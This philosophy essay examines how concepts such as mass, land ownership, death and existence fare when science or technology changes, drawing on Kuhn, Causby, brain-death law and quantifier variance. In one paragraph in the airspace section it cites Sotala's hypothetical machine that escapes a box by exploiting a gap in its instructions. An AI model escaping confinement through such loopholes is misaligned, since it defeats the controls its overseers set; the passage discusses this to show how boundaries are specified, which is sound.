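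What Newtonians believed would be better evidence, but it gives some support to each interpretation. They thought of mass as the quantity of matter in a body, which favours rest mass, since a stone doesn't acquire more matter when somebody runs past it. But they also thought that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and that the total never changes. Suppose two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, meet head-on at 0.6 of the speed of light and stick together, and no heat escapes. The resulting lump is at rest and has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms, half a kilogram more than the two separate rest masses added together. The relativistic masses were 1.25 kilograms each before the collision, so their total was 2.5 kilograms both before and after. On this point, only relativistic mass behaves as Newtonians expected. Earman and Fine may be right that rest mass is the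 better match overall, but it isn't so much better that Newton's word must have referred to it.

### Incommensurability

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend drew a much more radical conclusion from the same example. In 1962 both described successive scientific theories as incommensurable, a term from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, readers took them to be attacking the rationality of science.

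Physicists usually say that Newton's laws can be derived from Einstein's as a special case at low speeds. Kuhn denied this in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, in a passage that *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) quotes at length. He says the derived laws look like Newton's but are about Einstein's quantities. Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einstein's is convertible with energy. Kuhn says that even at low speeds, where both can be measured in the same way, "they must not be conceived to be the same".

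Feyerabend argued that mass in classical physics belongs to a body by itself, whereas in relativity it is a relation between the body and a frame of reference, so the new theory cannot define the old concept. He concluded that the two theories have no logical relations. On his view, neither follows from the other, and their predictions cannot even contradict each other, because their words mean different things. He also wrote that such a new theory may imply that the old concepts apply to nothing. Classical mass would then be like phlogiston, and the objection to calling all Priestley's terms empty applies here with more force. Newtonians had weighed the Earth and predicted the return of comets, and it is hard to believe that none of those results was about anything.

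John Norton replies that two theories can differ in their claims about a thing and still refer to the same thing. At low speeds both theories assign the same mass to the Moon, and the laws in which they use that mass differ only by "scarcely measurable" errors. He compares this to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and the bag weighs 51, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Small errors don't matter when the possible answers are far apart, and Norton thinks the possible referents of "mass" are far apart too.

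This works well against Kuhn's suggestion that the referent must have changed because the beliefs did. It works less well against Field, because relativity offers two possible referents whose values are as close as we like at low enough speeds. Norton loosely identifies mass as the measure of a body's resistance to acceleration. For the body moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, that resistance is 1.25 times its rest mass if we push it sideways and about 1.95 times if we push it from behind. So his description adds another candidate and doesn't determine which one "mass" refers to.

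### Translating and learning

Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, reads Kuhn and Feyerabend as saying that the two concepts of mass are too different "to be compared at all". Both men rejected that reading. Feyerabend believed that experiments could decide between incommensurable theories, and Kuhn spent much of his later career explaining that he had meant something narrower. *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* separates a claim about the meanings of terms from a claim that scientists lack shared standards for judging theories, and notes that Kuhn eventually kept only the claim about meanings.

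In its later form, this claim concerns taxonomies, or systems for sorting things into kinds. Kuhn held that two kinds in one taxonomy cannot overlap unless one includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer, counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. We can't add Ptolemy's kind to the Copernican list, because it would partly overlap kinds already there and bring different laws with it. Mass is a quantity, not a kind of object, so it fits this scheme less neatly, but a similar point holds. A textbook that lists rest mass and relativistic mass can't add Newton's mass as a third entry, because no body has it.

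Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, explains why a change in one such word spreads to others. Students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from worked examples and the laws that connect them. One student may learn to measure mass by how much a known force accelerates a body, and then find by observation that gravity is proportional to mass. Another may learn mass from the law of gravity and find the law of acceleration by observation. They will agree about every body they weigh. But suppose the Moon's orbit turned out to differ slightly from the predicted one. Kuhn thinks the first student would feel free to change the law of gravity but not the law of acceleration, and the second would feel free to do the reverse. If both laws had to change, neither student could describe the change without giving "mass" a new meaning. The example is artificial, because real physicists learn by both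 routes at once, but it shows how people can share a word for years while holding different beliefs fixed.

Kuhn now used "incommensurability" to mean that no manual could replace each expression of one theory with an expression of the other and keep every true sentence true. The case of mass supports him. Translating Newton's "mass" as "rest mass" makes the momentum principle false, and translating it as "relativistic mass" makes mass vary between frames. A translator who used whichever term suited each sentence would hide that Newton thought he was talking about one thing throughout. A programmer who had to carry a machine's goal over from an old model of the world to a new one would face the same choice. Kuhn argues that water has a milder form of the problem. Chemists in 1750 took ice and steam to be different substances from water, so "H₂O" covers more than their word did. "Liquid H₂O"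 picks out nearly the same samples as their word, whereas no phrase of any length does this for Newton's "mass".

The case doesn't support the stronger conclusion that people on either side of such a change cannot understand each other. Physics students learn Newton's theory first and Einstein's a year or two later, and they solve problems in both. Kuhn agreed, writing that with enough effort a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another by learning the second language and keeping the two vocabularies apart. He explained Newton's concepts in plain modern English, and the American philosopher Donald Davidson used this kind of success in an argument against the very idea of rival conceptual schemes.

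Newton could have discovered the ambiguity himself. With a beam of fast particles and some help with the apparatus, he could have measured the particles' speed and momentum by methods he already accepted, and found that the ratio of momentum to speed rises as they go faster. Archimedes could similarly have melted the false gold and learned that it was not gold. But Newton would have had to choose which of two quantities to go on calling mass, and nothing in his earlier use of the word would have settled the choice.

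## Land ownership and death: concepts overtaken by technology

Phlogiston chemists were wrong about burning, and Newtonians were wrong to think that one quantity had all the properties they attributed to mass. A concept can also fail when its users have made no such mistake. Lawyers in 1850 knew that there was air above a field, and doctors in 1930 knew that a person whose heart and breathing had stopped for good was dead. Engineers then built aeroplanes and mechanical ventilators, which created situations that neither group had needed to classify before.

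English and American lawyers had long repeated a Latin maxim that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens, and everything below. They cited it in disputes over overhanging branches and telephone wires, and once over a horse that kicked someone through a fence. If we take the maxim literally, a flight across a continent trespasses against every landowner below.

### The Causbys' chickens

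In May 1942 American military aircraft began using an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina. One runway ended less than half a mile from the Causby family's 2.8-acre chicken farm. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *United States v. Causby*, planes on the approved glide path crossed the farm at 83 feet, 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. Bombers sometimes came low enough to blow old leaves off the branches, and at night their lights lit up the whole farm. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as six to ten in a day. After losing about 150 chickens, the family gave up the business.

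The Causbys sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The government replied that Congress had opened the navigable airspace to everyone, and that landowners do not own air they have never built in or otherwise occupied.

The Court decided for the family in 1946, by five votes to two. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", because it would expose every airline to countless lawsuits. But he thought that a landowner must control the air just above the ground, or nobody could put up a building, plant a tree or run a fence. He compared the flights to an elevated railway over the farm at the same height. A government that built one would plainly have taken something from the owner, even if none of the supports stood on the farm. Douglas concluded that people own at least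 as much of the space above their land as they can use in connection with it, even if they are not using it yet, and that the rest of the air is a public highway.

The maxim contained no such boundary, and Douglas declined to say exactly where the owner's share stopped, although airlines had to stay above 500 feet by day and 1,000 by night. Under his test, flights take property if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land. The Court sent the case back because the lower court had not specified what the government had taken: how many flights, at what height, by which kinds of plane, and for how long. The Causbys eventually received $1,060 for their land and $375 for their poultry, according to Air & Space Magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?*.

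Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that a man who makes a noise or shines a light on his neighbour's house may owe damages, but nobody would say he had taken the house. He objected that the Court had never before read the word "taken" so broadly, and he wanted Congress to make whatever adjustments air travel required. His objection has some force, because the majority had to decide what counts as taking the Causbys' property in order to decide what they owned, and the older cases did not clearly settle either question.

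### Had the law already answered?

The legal scholar Eric Claeys, in *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine*, calls the popular version of this story a fable. In that version, the law gave landowners the whole sky until Douglas abolished centuries of doctrine in a sentence. Claeys shows that judges had applied the doctrine less mechanically than that. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone repeated the maxim, but also wrote that light, air and water remain common property, which a person owns only while using them. In 1867 a Pennsylvania judge, hearing a complaint about a coal-burning flour mill, held that in practice an owner has a right only to as much of the surrounding air as his health, comfort and the safety of his property require. A federal appeals court remarked in 1936 that the maxim "was never taken literally".

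On Claeys's account, judges worked out the answer by asking what property in land is for. It exists so that people can put land to good use, and a plane high overhead does not stop them.

This purpose ruled out letting a farmer charge airliners a toll at 30,000 feet, or letting an airline fly through his orchard. At 83 feet the purpose gave less guidance, because the farm and the runway were both valuable uses and each interfered with the other. Claeys accepts that landowners, airlines and lawyers were for a time unsure how the courts would treat overflights. The concept of owning land was therefore unsettled for low flights, even though the maxim, read by itself, gave an answer for every height.

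Kaj Sotala, who writes about the design of safe AI, has drawn a general lesson from the dispute. If people define a boundary by certain features and another feature later becomes relevant, something may meet all the original conditions and still plainly not be what they wanted. Suppose creatures living on a flat surface have a forbidden area marked by a rectangle, and then discover a third dimension. The drawing doesn't determine whether the rectangle's walls go up forever or whether it has a roof, which would let a creature drop in from above without breaking the rule. Sotala's example is a machine told to stay inside a box. If it learned enough quantum mechanics, it might find a way out that its instructions, as it now understood them, did not forbid.

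The simplest way to extend the rectangle is to run its walls straight up without end. The maxim did this for land, and the courts rejected the result, so simplicity is not a reliable guide to what people want from a boundary. The analogy is loose in one respect, since landowners had always known about height, but strangers only later became able to travel through the space above them. This widens Sotala's point, because a boundary can also become unclear along a familiar dimension once somebody finds a way to move along it.

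### Death after the ventilator

Until the middle of the twentieth century, breathing, heartbeat and brain function always failed within minutes of one another. The brain stem, the lowest part of the brain, drives breathing. When it fails, breathing stops, and the heart soon runs out of oxygen and stops too. If the heart fails first, the brain loses its blood supply and soon dies. Doctors could therefore check for a pulse without having to decide which of these failures was death.

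A ventilator supplies oxygen to patients who cannot breathe. Because the heart has its own pacemaker, this oxygen can keep it beating after the brain has stopped working. By the 1960s, hospitals had a number of patients in this condition. *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr 2023) describes how doctors and families were unsure whether these patients were alive, whether switching off the machine would kill them or let them die, and whether surgeons could use their organs.

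In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to be unresponsive even to pain, make no movement, show no reflexes and take no breath during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity confirmed the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition. The committee gave two practical reasons for the change. Patients who would never recover were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and an obsolete criterion could cause controversy over organs for transplants. Christiaan Barnard had carried out the first human heart transplant eight months earlier. The committee explained how to diagnose the condition much more fully than why it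 should count as death.

American states passed differing laws, and in 1981 a presidential commission recommended a single model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the Act, people are dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if their entire brain, including the brain stem, has irreversibly stopped functioning. The commission argued that these were two ways of recognising the same event, the end of the body as an integrated whole.

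If the commission was right, death is rather like water. On its view, the word had always referred to that one event, and the ventilator only made it harder to detect. But in 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which patients met the tests for brain death but their hearts kept beating for at least a week. With a ventilator and good nursing, such bodies can digest food and heal wounds. Children's bodies can grow, and some pregnant women's bodies have sustained a pregnancy until doctors could deliver the baby. It is hard to believe that a body that does all this has stopped working as a whole. Earlier deaths do not settle whether these patients were dead, because in every corpse that doctors examined before ventilators existed, both the brain and the circulation had stopped, and nothing in earlier practice determined which of the two made the person dead.

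### Jahi McMath and the attempt to revise the Act

In December 2013 Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old girl, bled heavily after throat surgery at a hospital in Oakland, California, and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but three days after the operation they found that she met the criteria for brain death. A court-appointed neurologist agreed, a judge accepted the finding, and the county issued a death certificate. Her family believed that a girl with a beating heart was alive. They moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds. She spent more than four years there on a ventilator and went through puberty. Shewmon watched her family's videos and became convinced that she sometimes moved when asked to, though other neurologists were not persuaded. Her heart stopped again in June 2018, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

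The McMath case involved two disputes. One was about whether she met the tests for brain death. If Shewmon was right about the movements, she did not meet them at that point, and a superintelligence with a perfect scan might have shown this. The other was about whether someone who does meet the tests is dead. The family had rejected the verdict from the start, when the hospital's doctors and the court's expert agreed about the state of her brain, and a better scan would not have settled that disagreement.

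The Act also fits medical practice badly. In many patients who meet the standard criteria for brain death, the hypothalamus still helps regulate the body's water. That is a brain function, so on a literal reading of the Act these patients are not dead, but doctors declare them dead anyway. The other half of the Act requires that circulation has stopped irreversibly, yet surgeons who recover organs after a donor's heart has stopped usually wait only a few minutes, when it might still be possible to restart it. In a newer procedure, they block the arteries to the brain and then restore circulation inside the donor's body.

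In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, appointed a committee to revise the Act. The committee considered replacing "irreversible" with "permanent", listing the brain functions whose loss counts as death, and letting people opt out of being declared dead on the basis of brain death. Its members could not agree, and in September 2023 the commission paused the project, leaving the 1981 wording in place.

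### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a general account of such difficulties in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He asked what we should say about an animal that seems to be a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or can come back to life when ordinary cats cannot. Similarly, a metal might pass every test for gold and then give off a new kind of radiation. We have no rule ready for these cases. Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over ordinary piles, and they could remove the hesitation by agreeing on a number of grains. People don't hesitate over ordinary gold, but no definition of it can cover every possibility, because we cannot list the ones we have not thought of.

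On Putnam's view, the hidden structure of gold would settle many of Waismann's cases, whether or not we had anticipated them. Property in land has no such structure, so the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found open texture useful for describing law. For example, a town bans vehicles from its park, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The people who made the rule had never weighed the quiet of the park against the child's enjoyment, so in Hart's view officials have to choose between the two, and their choice settles what the rule is meant to achieve.

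People can also fill such a gap without noticing that they have made a choice. The philosopher Mark Wilson showed this with a story in his 1982 paper "Predicate Meets Property", and Maher retells a later version of it in *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness*. A tribe of Druids lives on a remote island and speaks an old form of English. When a bomber appears overhead, they cry out that a great silver bird is falling from the sky, and they go on calling planes birds even after they have mastered modern biology. Suppose instead that they first find the plane on the ground in the jungle, with its crew using it as a shelter. They then call it a great silver house, and later conclude that some houses fly. In both cases, their new use of the word is consistent with everything they had said before.

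According to Wilson, there was no fact of the matter about whether the bomber was a bird before anyone on the island had seen it. The islanders' standards made it wrong to call a leaf a bird, but they did not extend to bombers. He compares words to measuring instruments. A mercury thermometer measures air temperature only under suitable conditions, such as shade, because in sunlight it also responds to radiation from nearby objects. Words also work only within a range of conditions that their users take for granted. For example, a pulse was a good sign of life before there were ventilators.

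### Was the verdict fixed in advance?

In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, Jackman (1999) argues that a word's later use can determine what it meant all along. In his variant, the islanders believe that only "aves" fly and that all "aves" are alive. After seeing planes in the air, they give up the belief that all "aves" are alive. If they had first seen a plane on the ground, they would instead have given up the belief that only "aves" fly. Either way, they think they have kept the word's old meaning and corrected a false belief, and Jackman thinks they are right.

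Jackman adds a real example. Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra from Kenya, and a few years later they gave a different name to one from what is now Zimbabwe. They eventually found that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, he thinks, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species, and we would now say that the name had always meant the whole species.

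Many philosophers find it hard to accept that a word's meaning in 1820 depended on where naturalists later travelled. Jackman replies that this involves no backwards causation. A 1995 prediction that Clinton would win re-election was true because of how people voted in 1996, and nobody thinks those votes affected the past. This answers the worry about causation, but the comparison is imperfect because everyone knew in 1995 what the prediction meant.

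*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* raises a different objection, that an islander could have meant the same thing throughout only if he had a standing belief that allowed for things he had never imagined. This requirement seems too strong, because Jackman locates meaning in a practice that speakers share with their successors, not only in what each speaker believes. A weaker part of Jackman's case is the islanders' own certainty. They would have felt just as sure if the plane had turned up on the ground, so their certainty is no evidence of which meaning the word already had.

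A superintelligence that knew everything about the islanders and the bomber's route could have predicted that they would say "bird". But it could not have shown them from their past usage that "bird" was correct, because the same usage came before "house" in the other version of the story. If Jackman is right and only one future was possible, the machine would also have known what the word already meant, but it would have learned this by forecasting the islanders' decision. If it could choose where the plane came down, it could also have chosen the meaning.

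The order of events may have influenced the concept of death in the same way. If ventilators had become common long before anyone could transplant a heart, doctors might have described these patients as living people beyond help and asked only when to stop treatment.

### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Hopster and Löhr call a challenge of this sort a conceptual disruption, and they distinguish three types. A conceptual gap arises when no existing concept fits the new thing. In a conceptual overlap, more than one fits. A conceptual misalignment occurs when a concept applies easily enough but does not serve the goals or values of the people who use it. All three descriptions can be applied to both cases:

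| Type | Low flights | Patients on ventilators |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | No established category for a right to the lowest air only | No established category for a body with a heartbeat but no working brain |
| Overlap | The air is part of the farm and part of a public highway | The patient is alive by the heartbeat and dead by the brain |
| Misalignment | The maxim makes every flight a trespass | The pulse test counts as alive a patient who will never wake |

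In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster (2023) acknowledges that one person may see a gap where another sees an overlap. This choice can affect which remedy looks sufficient. Hopster and Löhr treat the ventilator case as a gap, which doctors filled by introducing the concept of brain death and rules for it. If that were the whole problem, the new concept should have solved it. But the McMath family could understand what brain death was and still deny that it was death. Their dispute looks more like an overlap, where people have to decide which of two existing concepts should govern what they do.

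Taken literally, the maxim gave a clear answer about airspace that hardly anyone wanted, so misalignment describes it best. If Claeys is right that judges always read the maxim alongside ideas about common air, overlap describes their position better.

### Do courts and legislatures make the problem harmless?

A lawyer might say that none of this should worry anyone, because courts and legislatures exist to fill such gaps. Hopster grants that some looseness in concepts is useful, since it lets people interpret them differently in different settings. The history of airspace mostly supports the lawyer's view. The Causbys got some money, air travel flourished, and people kept buying and selling land without knowing exactly how much of the airspace above it they owned.

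Even so, the repair was slow and left odd results. Congress declared a public right of flight in 1926, but the Supreme Court took another twenty years to say what rights landowners kept. In *Batten v. United States* (1962), a divided appeals court refused compensation to people living beside an air base who had proved substantial damage from noise, vibration and smoke. It refused because the planes did not fly directly over their land, though bombers passing slightly to one side would presumably have frightened the Causbys' chickens just as much.

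Death is a much harder case for the lawyer's reply. Legislatures adopted a legal definition, but doctors do not follow its literal wording, and the commission responsible for the model law could not agree on a better one. For a time, McMath was legally dead in California while New Jersey allowed her family to treat her as alive. If a court draws the line for airspace in the wrong place, it can award damages later, but it can do nothing for a patient whose heart surgeons have already removed. Doctors in the 1960s also had to decide what to do with patients long before any legislature had said whether those patients were dead.

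Institutions therefore cope best when people roughly agree on what they want from a concept and have time to correct mistakes. A superintelligence that kept producing new kinds of cases might leave much less time than the aeroplane did. The lawyer's reply also depends on someone having the authority to decide. A legislature can define "dead" for the purposes of a statute, but it has no comparable authority over what exists or what is true.

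## Existence: whether "there is" could mean something else

Some philosophers think that our choice of language partly settles what exists. Their usual example comes from Hilary Putnam, who asks us to imagine a world that contains three indivisible atoms and nothing else. Someone who counts only the atoms, a, b and c, will say that this world contains three objects. But some Polish logicians held that any objects together make up a further object, their sum, and someone who agrees with them will count seven: a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c. Both people know where each atom is and what it is doing. Putnam thought it makes no sense to ask which of them is right until we have said which way of counting we are using.

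The atom counter means to count everything, and she denies that there are any sums. She is not like someone who says "there's no beer" and is ignoring the beer in the shops. It is also hard to blame the disagreement on the word "object", because the count can be stated without it. In logic, "there are exactly three things" means that there is an x, a y and a z, no two the same, and that everything is the same as one of them. Apart from words like "and" and "not", this contains only "there is", "everything" and "the same". If the two counters speak different languages, they must mean different things by one of these expressions. The obvious candidate is "there is", which logicians call the existential quantifier and write as ∃.

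When the sum counter says that a+b exists, the atom counter can take him to mean that a and b exist. She can take his seven objects to be the seven ways of picking one or more atoms out of three. This suggests that they disagree only about words, but it doesn't prove it. A sceptic can also paraphrase everything the villagers say about their ghost as remarks about creaking stairs, and the villagers may still believe something false.

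Philosophers have the same argument about the actual world. Theodore Sider (2023), in *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance*, describes a universalist, who believes that any things whatever, even Sider's nose and the Eiffel Tower, have a sum, and an organicist, who believes that the only material objects are living things and particles without parts. The organicist denies that there are tables but agrees that there are particles arranged like a table, so pointing at a supposed table would not change his mind.

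### Existence and the quantifier

The standard account of what we commit ourselves to when we say that something exists comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. *On What There Is* (1948) begins with an old riddle. If Pegasus does not exist, what are we saying does not exist? Quine answers that we can deny that Pegasus exists without granting Pegasus any kind of being. He uses Bertrand Russell's method for analysing descriptions to replace "Pegasus" with a description such as "the winged horse that Bellerophon captured". To deny that Pegasus exists is then to say that either nothing is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured, or more than one thing is. No part of that sentence is meant to name Pegasus. If we had no description, we could invent a verb and say that nothing "pegasizes".

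On Quine's view, speakers commit themselves to the existence of something by saying that there is such a thing, not by using a name. His slogan is that to be is to be the value of a variable, such as the x in "there is an x such that x is a dog". Someone who says that some dogs are white has to believe in white dogs, but not in whiteness or doghood. Someone who says that some species can interbreed has to believe in species, unless she can make the same point without saying that there are species.

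This test shows what must exist if a theory is true. Quine thinks we should decide what really exists by adopting the simplest overall scheme that fits our experience, as physicists do when they choose a theory. He warns against concluding from this attention to language that "what there is depends on words". But he admits that simplicity is not a clear standard, and it gives little help in Putnam's world. The atom counter believes in fewer things, but her rule that atoms never make up anything is no simpler than the rule that they always do. The four extra objects don't change any predictions, so it is unclear whether they count against a theory.

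### Questions inside and outside a framework

Carnap thought that some questions about existence have no answer to discover. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he says that to talk about a new kind of thing, people must first adopt a linguistic framework, a set of new expressions with rules for using them. Within the framework for everyday things, they can ask what he calls internal questions, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk or whether King Arthur really lived, and answer them by observation. Within the framework for numbers, they answer internal questions by logic, and the answer to "are there numbers?" is trivially yes, because five is a number.

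Philosophers who argue about whether numbers exist are not satisfied with that answer. They want to know whether the whole system of numbers is real, which Carnap calls an external question. He replies that being real, in the scientific sense, means being an element of a system, so the concept can't apply to the system itself. He could not think of any evidence that both sides would accept as relevant. That leaves only a practical decision about whether to use the framework. Talk of things works well in everyday life, and Carnap thinks this makes such talk advisable but doesn't confirm that the world of things is real.

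On this account, the people counting objects in Putnam's example use different frameworks, and each gives the right answer within their own. A superintelligence could tell them which framework makes calculations easier, but not which number is correct.

Quine objected in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology* (1951) that "are there numbers?" looks special only if a language reserves separate variables for numbers. If the same x can stand for a number, a swan or anything else, the question is whether some things are numbers, just as "are there black swans?" asks whether some things are black swans. It would be odd for a change of notation to turn a question of fact into a practical choice.

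Quine's deeper objection was that Carnap needs a firm line between sentences that are true because of the rules of a language and those that are true because of how the world is, and that there is no such line. Quine thought that we test science as a whole against experience, and that logic and mathematics differ from physics only in being further from observation. He would agree that accepting numbers is a matter of choosing a convenient scheme if Carnap said the same about every scientific hypothesis.

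Scholars still disagree about how fair Quine was to Carnap. Morris (2023), in *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories*, defends Quine's reading of the external questions but denies that the corresponding internal ones always have trivial answers. Quine's point about notation seems right, and the history of mass supports his view that measurements can overturn very basic principles. But neither objection refutes Carnap's remark about evidence, because no observation favours seven objects over three, however we write the variables.

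### Several meanings of "there is"

It is also unclear what a framework is. According to *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton 2021), the philosopher Matti Eklund takes it to be simply a natural language, such as English. This would bring Carnap close to Eli Hirsch, the main defender of quantifier variance. *Quantifier variance without collapse* (Halvorson 2016) quotes a definition of this view, on which "there is" has many possible meanings that are "equally neutral and equally adequate for describing all the facts".

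Everyone agrees that the word "something" could have meant "fish", so Hirsch's claim is interesting only if the other meanings are still meanings of existence. His main requirement is that people still reason with the word in the usual way, for example by inferring "something is a dog" from "Fido is a dog". Sider explains how the rest of their usage might change. English speakers might begin to deny "there is a chair in this room" while looking at a chair, yet still say that a chair is an artefact for sitting on and use "something" in arguments exactly as before. On Hirsch's view, they would not be mistaken about furniture, because they would now be speaking a different language, which Sider calls Organicese, in which "there are no chairs" is true.

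For Hirsch, the only question left for the universalist and the organicist is which language they are speaking. They are speaking English, in which there plainly are chairs, so he thinks no surprising answer can be right. On his view, a superintelligence could not discover that chairs do not exist, any more than it could discover that bachelors are married. But he does not think language creates chairs. If we all switched to Organicese, we could still sit on what we now call chairs. In a passage that EncycloSearch reproduces, he says that quantifier variance makes no claim about what the world is like.

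In this version, all the languages describe the same particles and differ only over which groups of particles make up a thing. Sider distinguishes other versions that have no such common base. For example, some philosophers think we can introduce directions simply by stipulating that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. Others introduce numbers by a similar rule. If both rules work by giving "there is" a new meaning, then asking whether the number three is identical to some direction seems misguided, because neither rule covers the question and there are no atoms to inspect in either case. A mind that introduced new kinds of objects in this way might be much harder to translate than Putnam's sum counter.

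### One meaning that fits the world

Sider agrees with Hirsch that "there is" can have several meanings, but he thinks that one of them may fit the world better than the rest. Physicists sort particles by their charge. They could instead group together all those that either are electrons or were within a mile of a cow last Tuesday, and they could say many true things in these terms. But the particles in that group need not have anything in common, and it is natural to think that the world is not divided up that way. Sider extends this idea from predicates to logic. He believes that one meaning of the quantifier carves reality "at its logical joints". He calls a language whose quantifier has this meaning "Ontologese", and in Ontologese the two counters really disagree.

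He includes the quantifier because nobody can do without it. *quantifier variance ontological pluralism and other fun stuff*, an online discussion, quotes his earlier paper "Ontological Realism", where he says that every serious theory quantifies, from physics to folk theories. If we believe that charge is part of the world's structure because we need it for our best physics, then we should believe the same about quantification. This is a reasonable argument against someone who thinks that we can learn about structure from physics but never from logic. It is less effective against Hirsch, because both of Putnam's counters quantify. Even if everyone needs some quantifier, that does not show that one meaning is better than the others, or how we would find out which one.

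Sider thinks that only things without parts exist in the fundamental sense, leaving aside sets, about which he is undecided. But he also thinks we would be misinterpreting ordinary speakers if we said they were wrong about chairs. They use "there is" in a broader sense, and in that sense there are chairs. So even if a superintelligence proved Sider right, it would not show that our everyday concept of existence is empty, only that it does not fit the deepest structure of the world, and ordinary speakers never claimed that it did.

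### The collapse argument

Some philosophers think that logic alone refutes Hirsch. Their argument, which derives from the logician J. H. Harris, depends on the two rules that govern the quantifier:

- **Introduction:** from "k is F", infer ∃xFx, that is, "something is F".
- **Elimination:** given ∃xFx, choose a new name k and assume "k is F". Whatever follows, if it does not mention k or rely on any other assumption about k, also follows from ∃xFx.

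Suppose one language contains both the atom counter's quantifier, ∃₃, and the sum counter's, ∃₇, and let F mean "has parts".

1. ∃₇xFx. (The sum counter is right that something has parts.)
2. Fk. (Assume this, with k as a new name.)
3. ∃₃xFx. (This follows from line 2 by the introduction rule for ∃₃.)
4. Line 3 does not mention k, so by the elimination rule for ∃₇ it follows from line 1.

If we exchange the two quantifiers, the same steps take us from ∃₃xFx to ∃₇xFx. Since F could be any predicate, the two quantifiers are equivalent. But the sum counter was supposed to speak truly when he said that something has parts, and the atom counter when she denied it. They can't both be right if both quantifiers obey the rules.

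Jared Warren (2014), in *Quantifier Variance and the Collapse Argument*, replies that the argument has two readings. On one it is sound but does not refute quantifier variance, and on the other it is unsound. The difference may depend on which names the introduction rule covers at line 3. The atom counter accepted the rule for names in her own language, none of which refers to anything with parts. If the rule still covers only those names, it doesn't cover k, and line 3 does not follow. If we extend the rule to every name in the combined language, line 3 does follow, but ∃₃ no longer means what she meant. The proof then shows that a single language can't contain two such quantifiers with different meanings. Hirsch can accept this, because he claimed only that their meanings can differ between languages.

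The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but the sum counter may still claim to be right. He will say that in the combined language ∃₃ just means "there is an atom that", so the atom counter was leaving things out. Sider calls this a formidable challenge for anyone who believes in quantifier variance. They must either deny that the smaller meanings are restrictions of the largest, or explain why it does not matter if they are.

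Cian Dorr's version of the collapse argument avoids mixing the languages, and Warren (2021), in *Quantifier variance, semantic collapse, and “genuine” quantifiers*, accepts that it needs a separate reply. Dorr treats the meaning of "something" as a function that takes a concept and returns a proposition. Given the concept of having parts, the atom counter's function returns a proposition, P₃, that is false in Putnam's world, and the sum counter's function returns one, P₇, that is true there. If the atom counter's function obeys the introduction rule, having parts entails P₃. If the sum counter's function obeys the elimination rule, whatever having parts entails in this way also follows from P₇. So if both functions obey these rules, P₇ entails P₃, which means that a truth entails a falsehood.

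Sider rejects Hirsch's view but offers a reply on its behalf. The atom counter should deny that her function obeys the introduction rule in this strong form. She would infer "something has parts" from any true sentence of the form "k has parts", where k names a thing, but her language has no true sentences of that form. Her habits of reasoning therefore never require P₃ to be true. She can even grant that a and b are arranged as the parts of a sum would be.

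But this reply gives the largest language a kind of privilege, since only a quantifier that counts everything the others leave out can obey the strong rules. Sider answers that such a quantifier is only the most sensitive, which is different from matching the structure of reality. Dorr does not regard his argument as decisive. It seems that logic does not rule out quantifier variance, but that its defenders have to give up the idea that all the languages are alike in every respect.

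### A language with no quantifiers

Quine himself presented a more drastic alternative in 1960, under the title "Variables Explained Away", and later developed it into predicate-functor logic. Its language consists of predicates and a few operators, called functors, that turn predicates into other predicates. It has no names, variables or quantifiers.

| Operator | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
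| Negation | Reverses a predicate | "barks" becomes "does not bark" |
| Product | Joins two predicates and keeps all their places | "is a dog" and "barks" become "one is a dog and the other barks" |
| Inversion | Changes the order of the places | "is a parent of" becomes "is a child of" |
| Reflection | Merges two places into one | "admires" becomes "admires itself" |
| Cropping | Removes a place | "admires" becomes "admires something" |

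To say that some dog barks, we take the product of "is a dog" and "barks", which is a predicate with two places. Reflection merges the two places into one, giving "is a dog and barks". Cropping removes the remaining place and leaves a complete sentence, which is true just when some dog barks. To say that everything barks, we negate "barks", crop it and negate the result. Quine showed that a few such operators can express whatever a complete sentence of ordinary quantified logic can express.

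Quine's slogan doesn't immediately settle whether people who speak only this language have our concept of existence, because they have no variables and therefore no values of variables. We can apply the slogan only after translating their sentences into ours. The table explains cropping with the word "something", but native speakers would learn the operator by using it, as children learn "there is".

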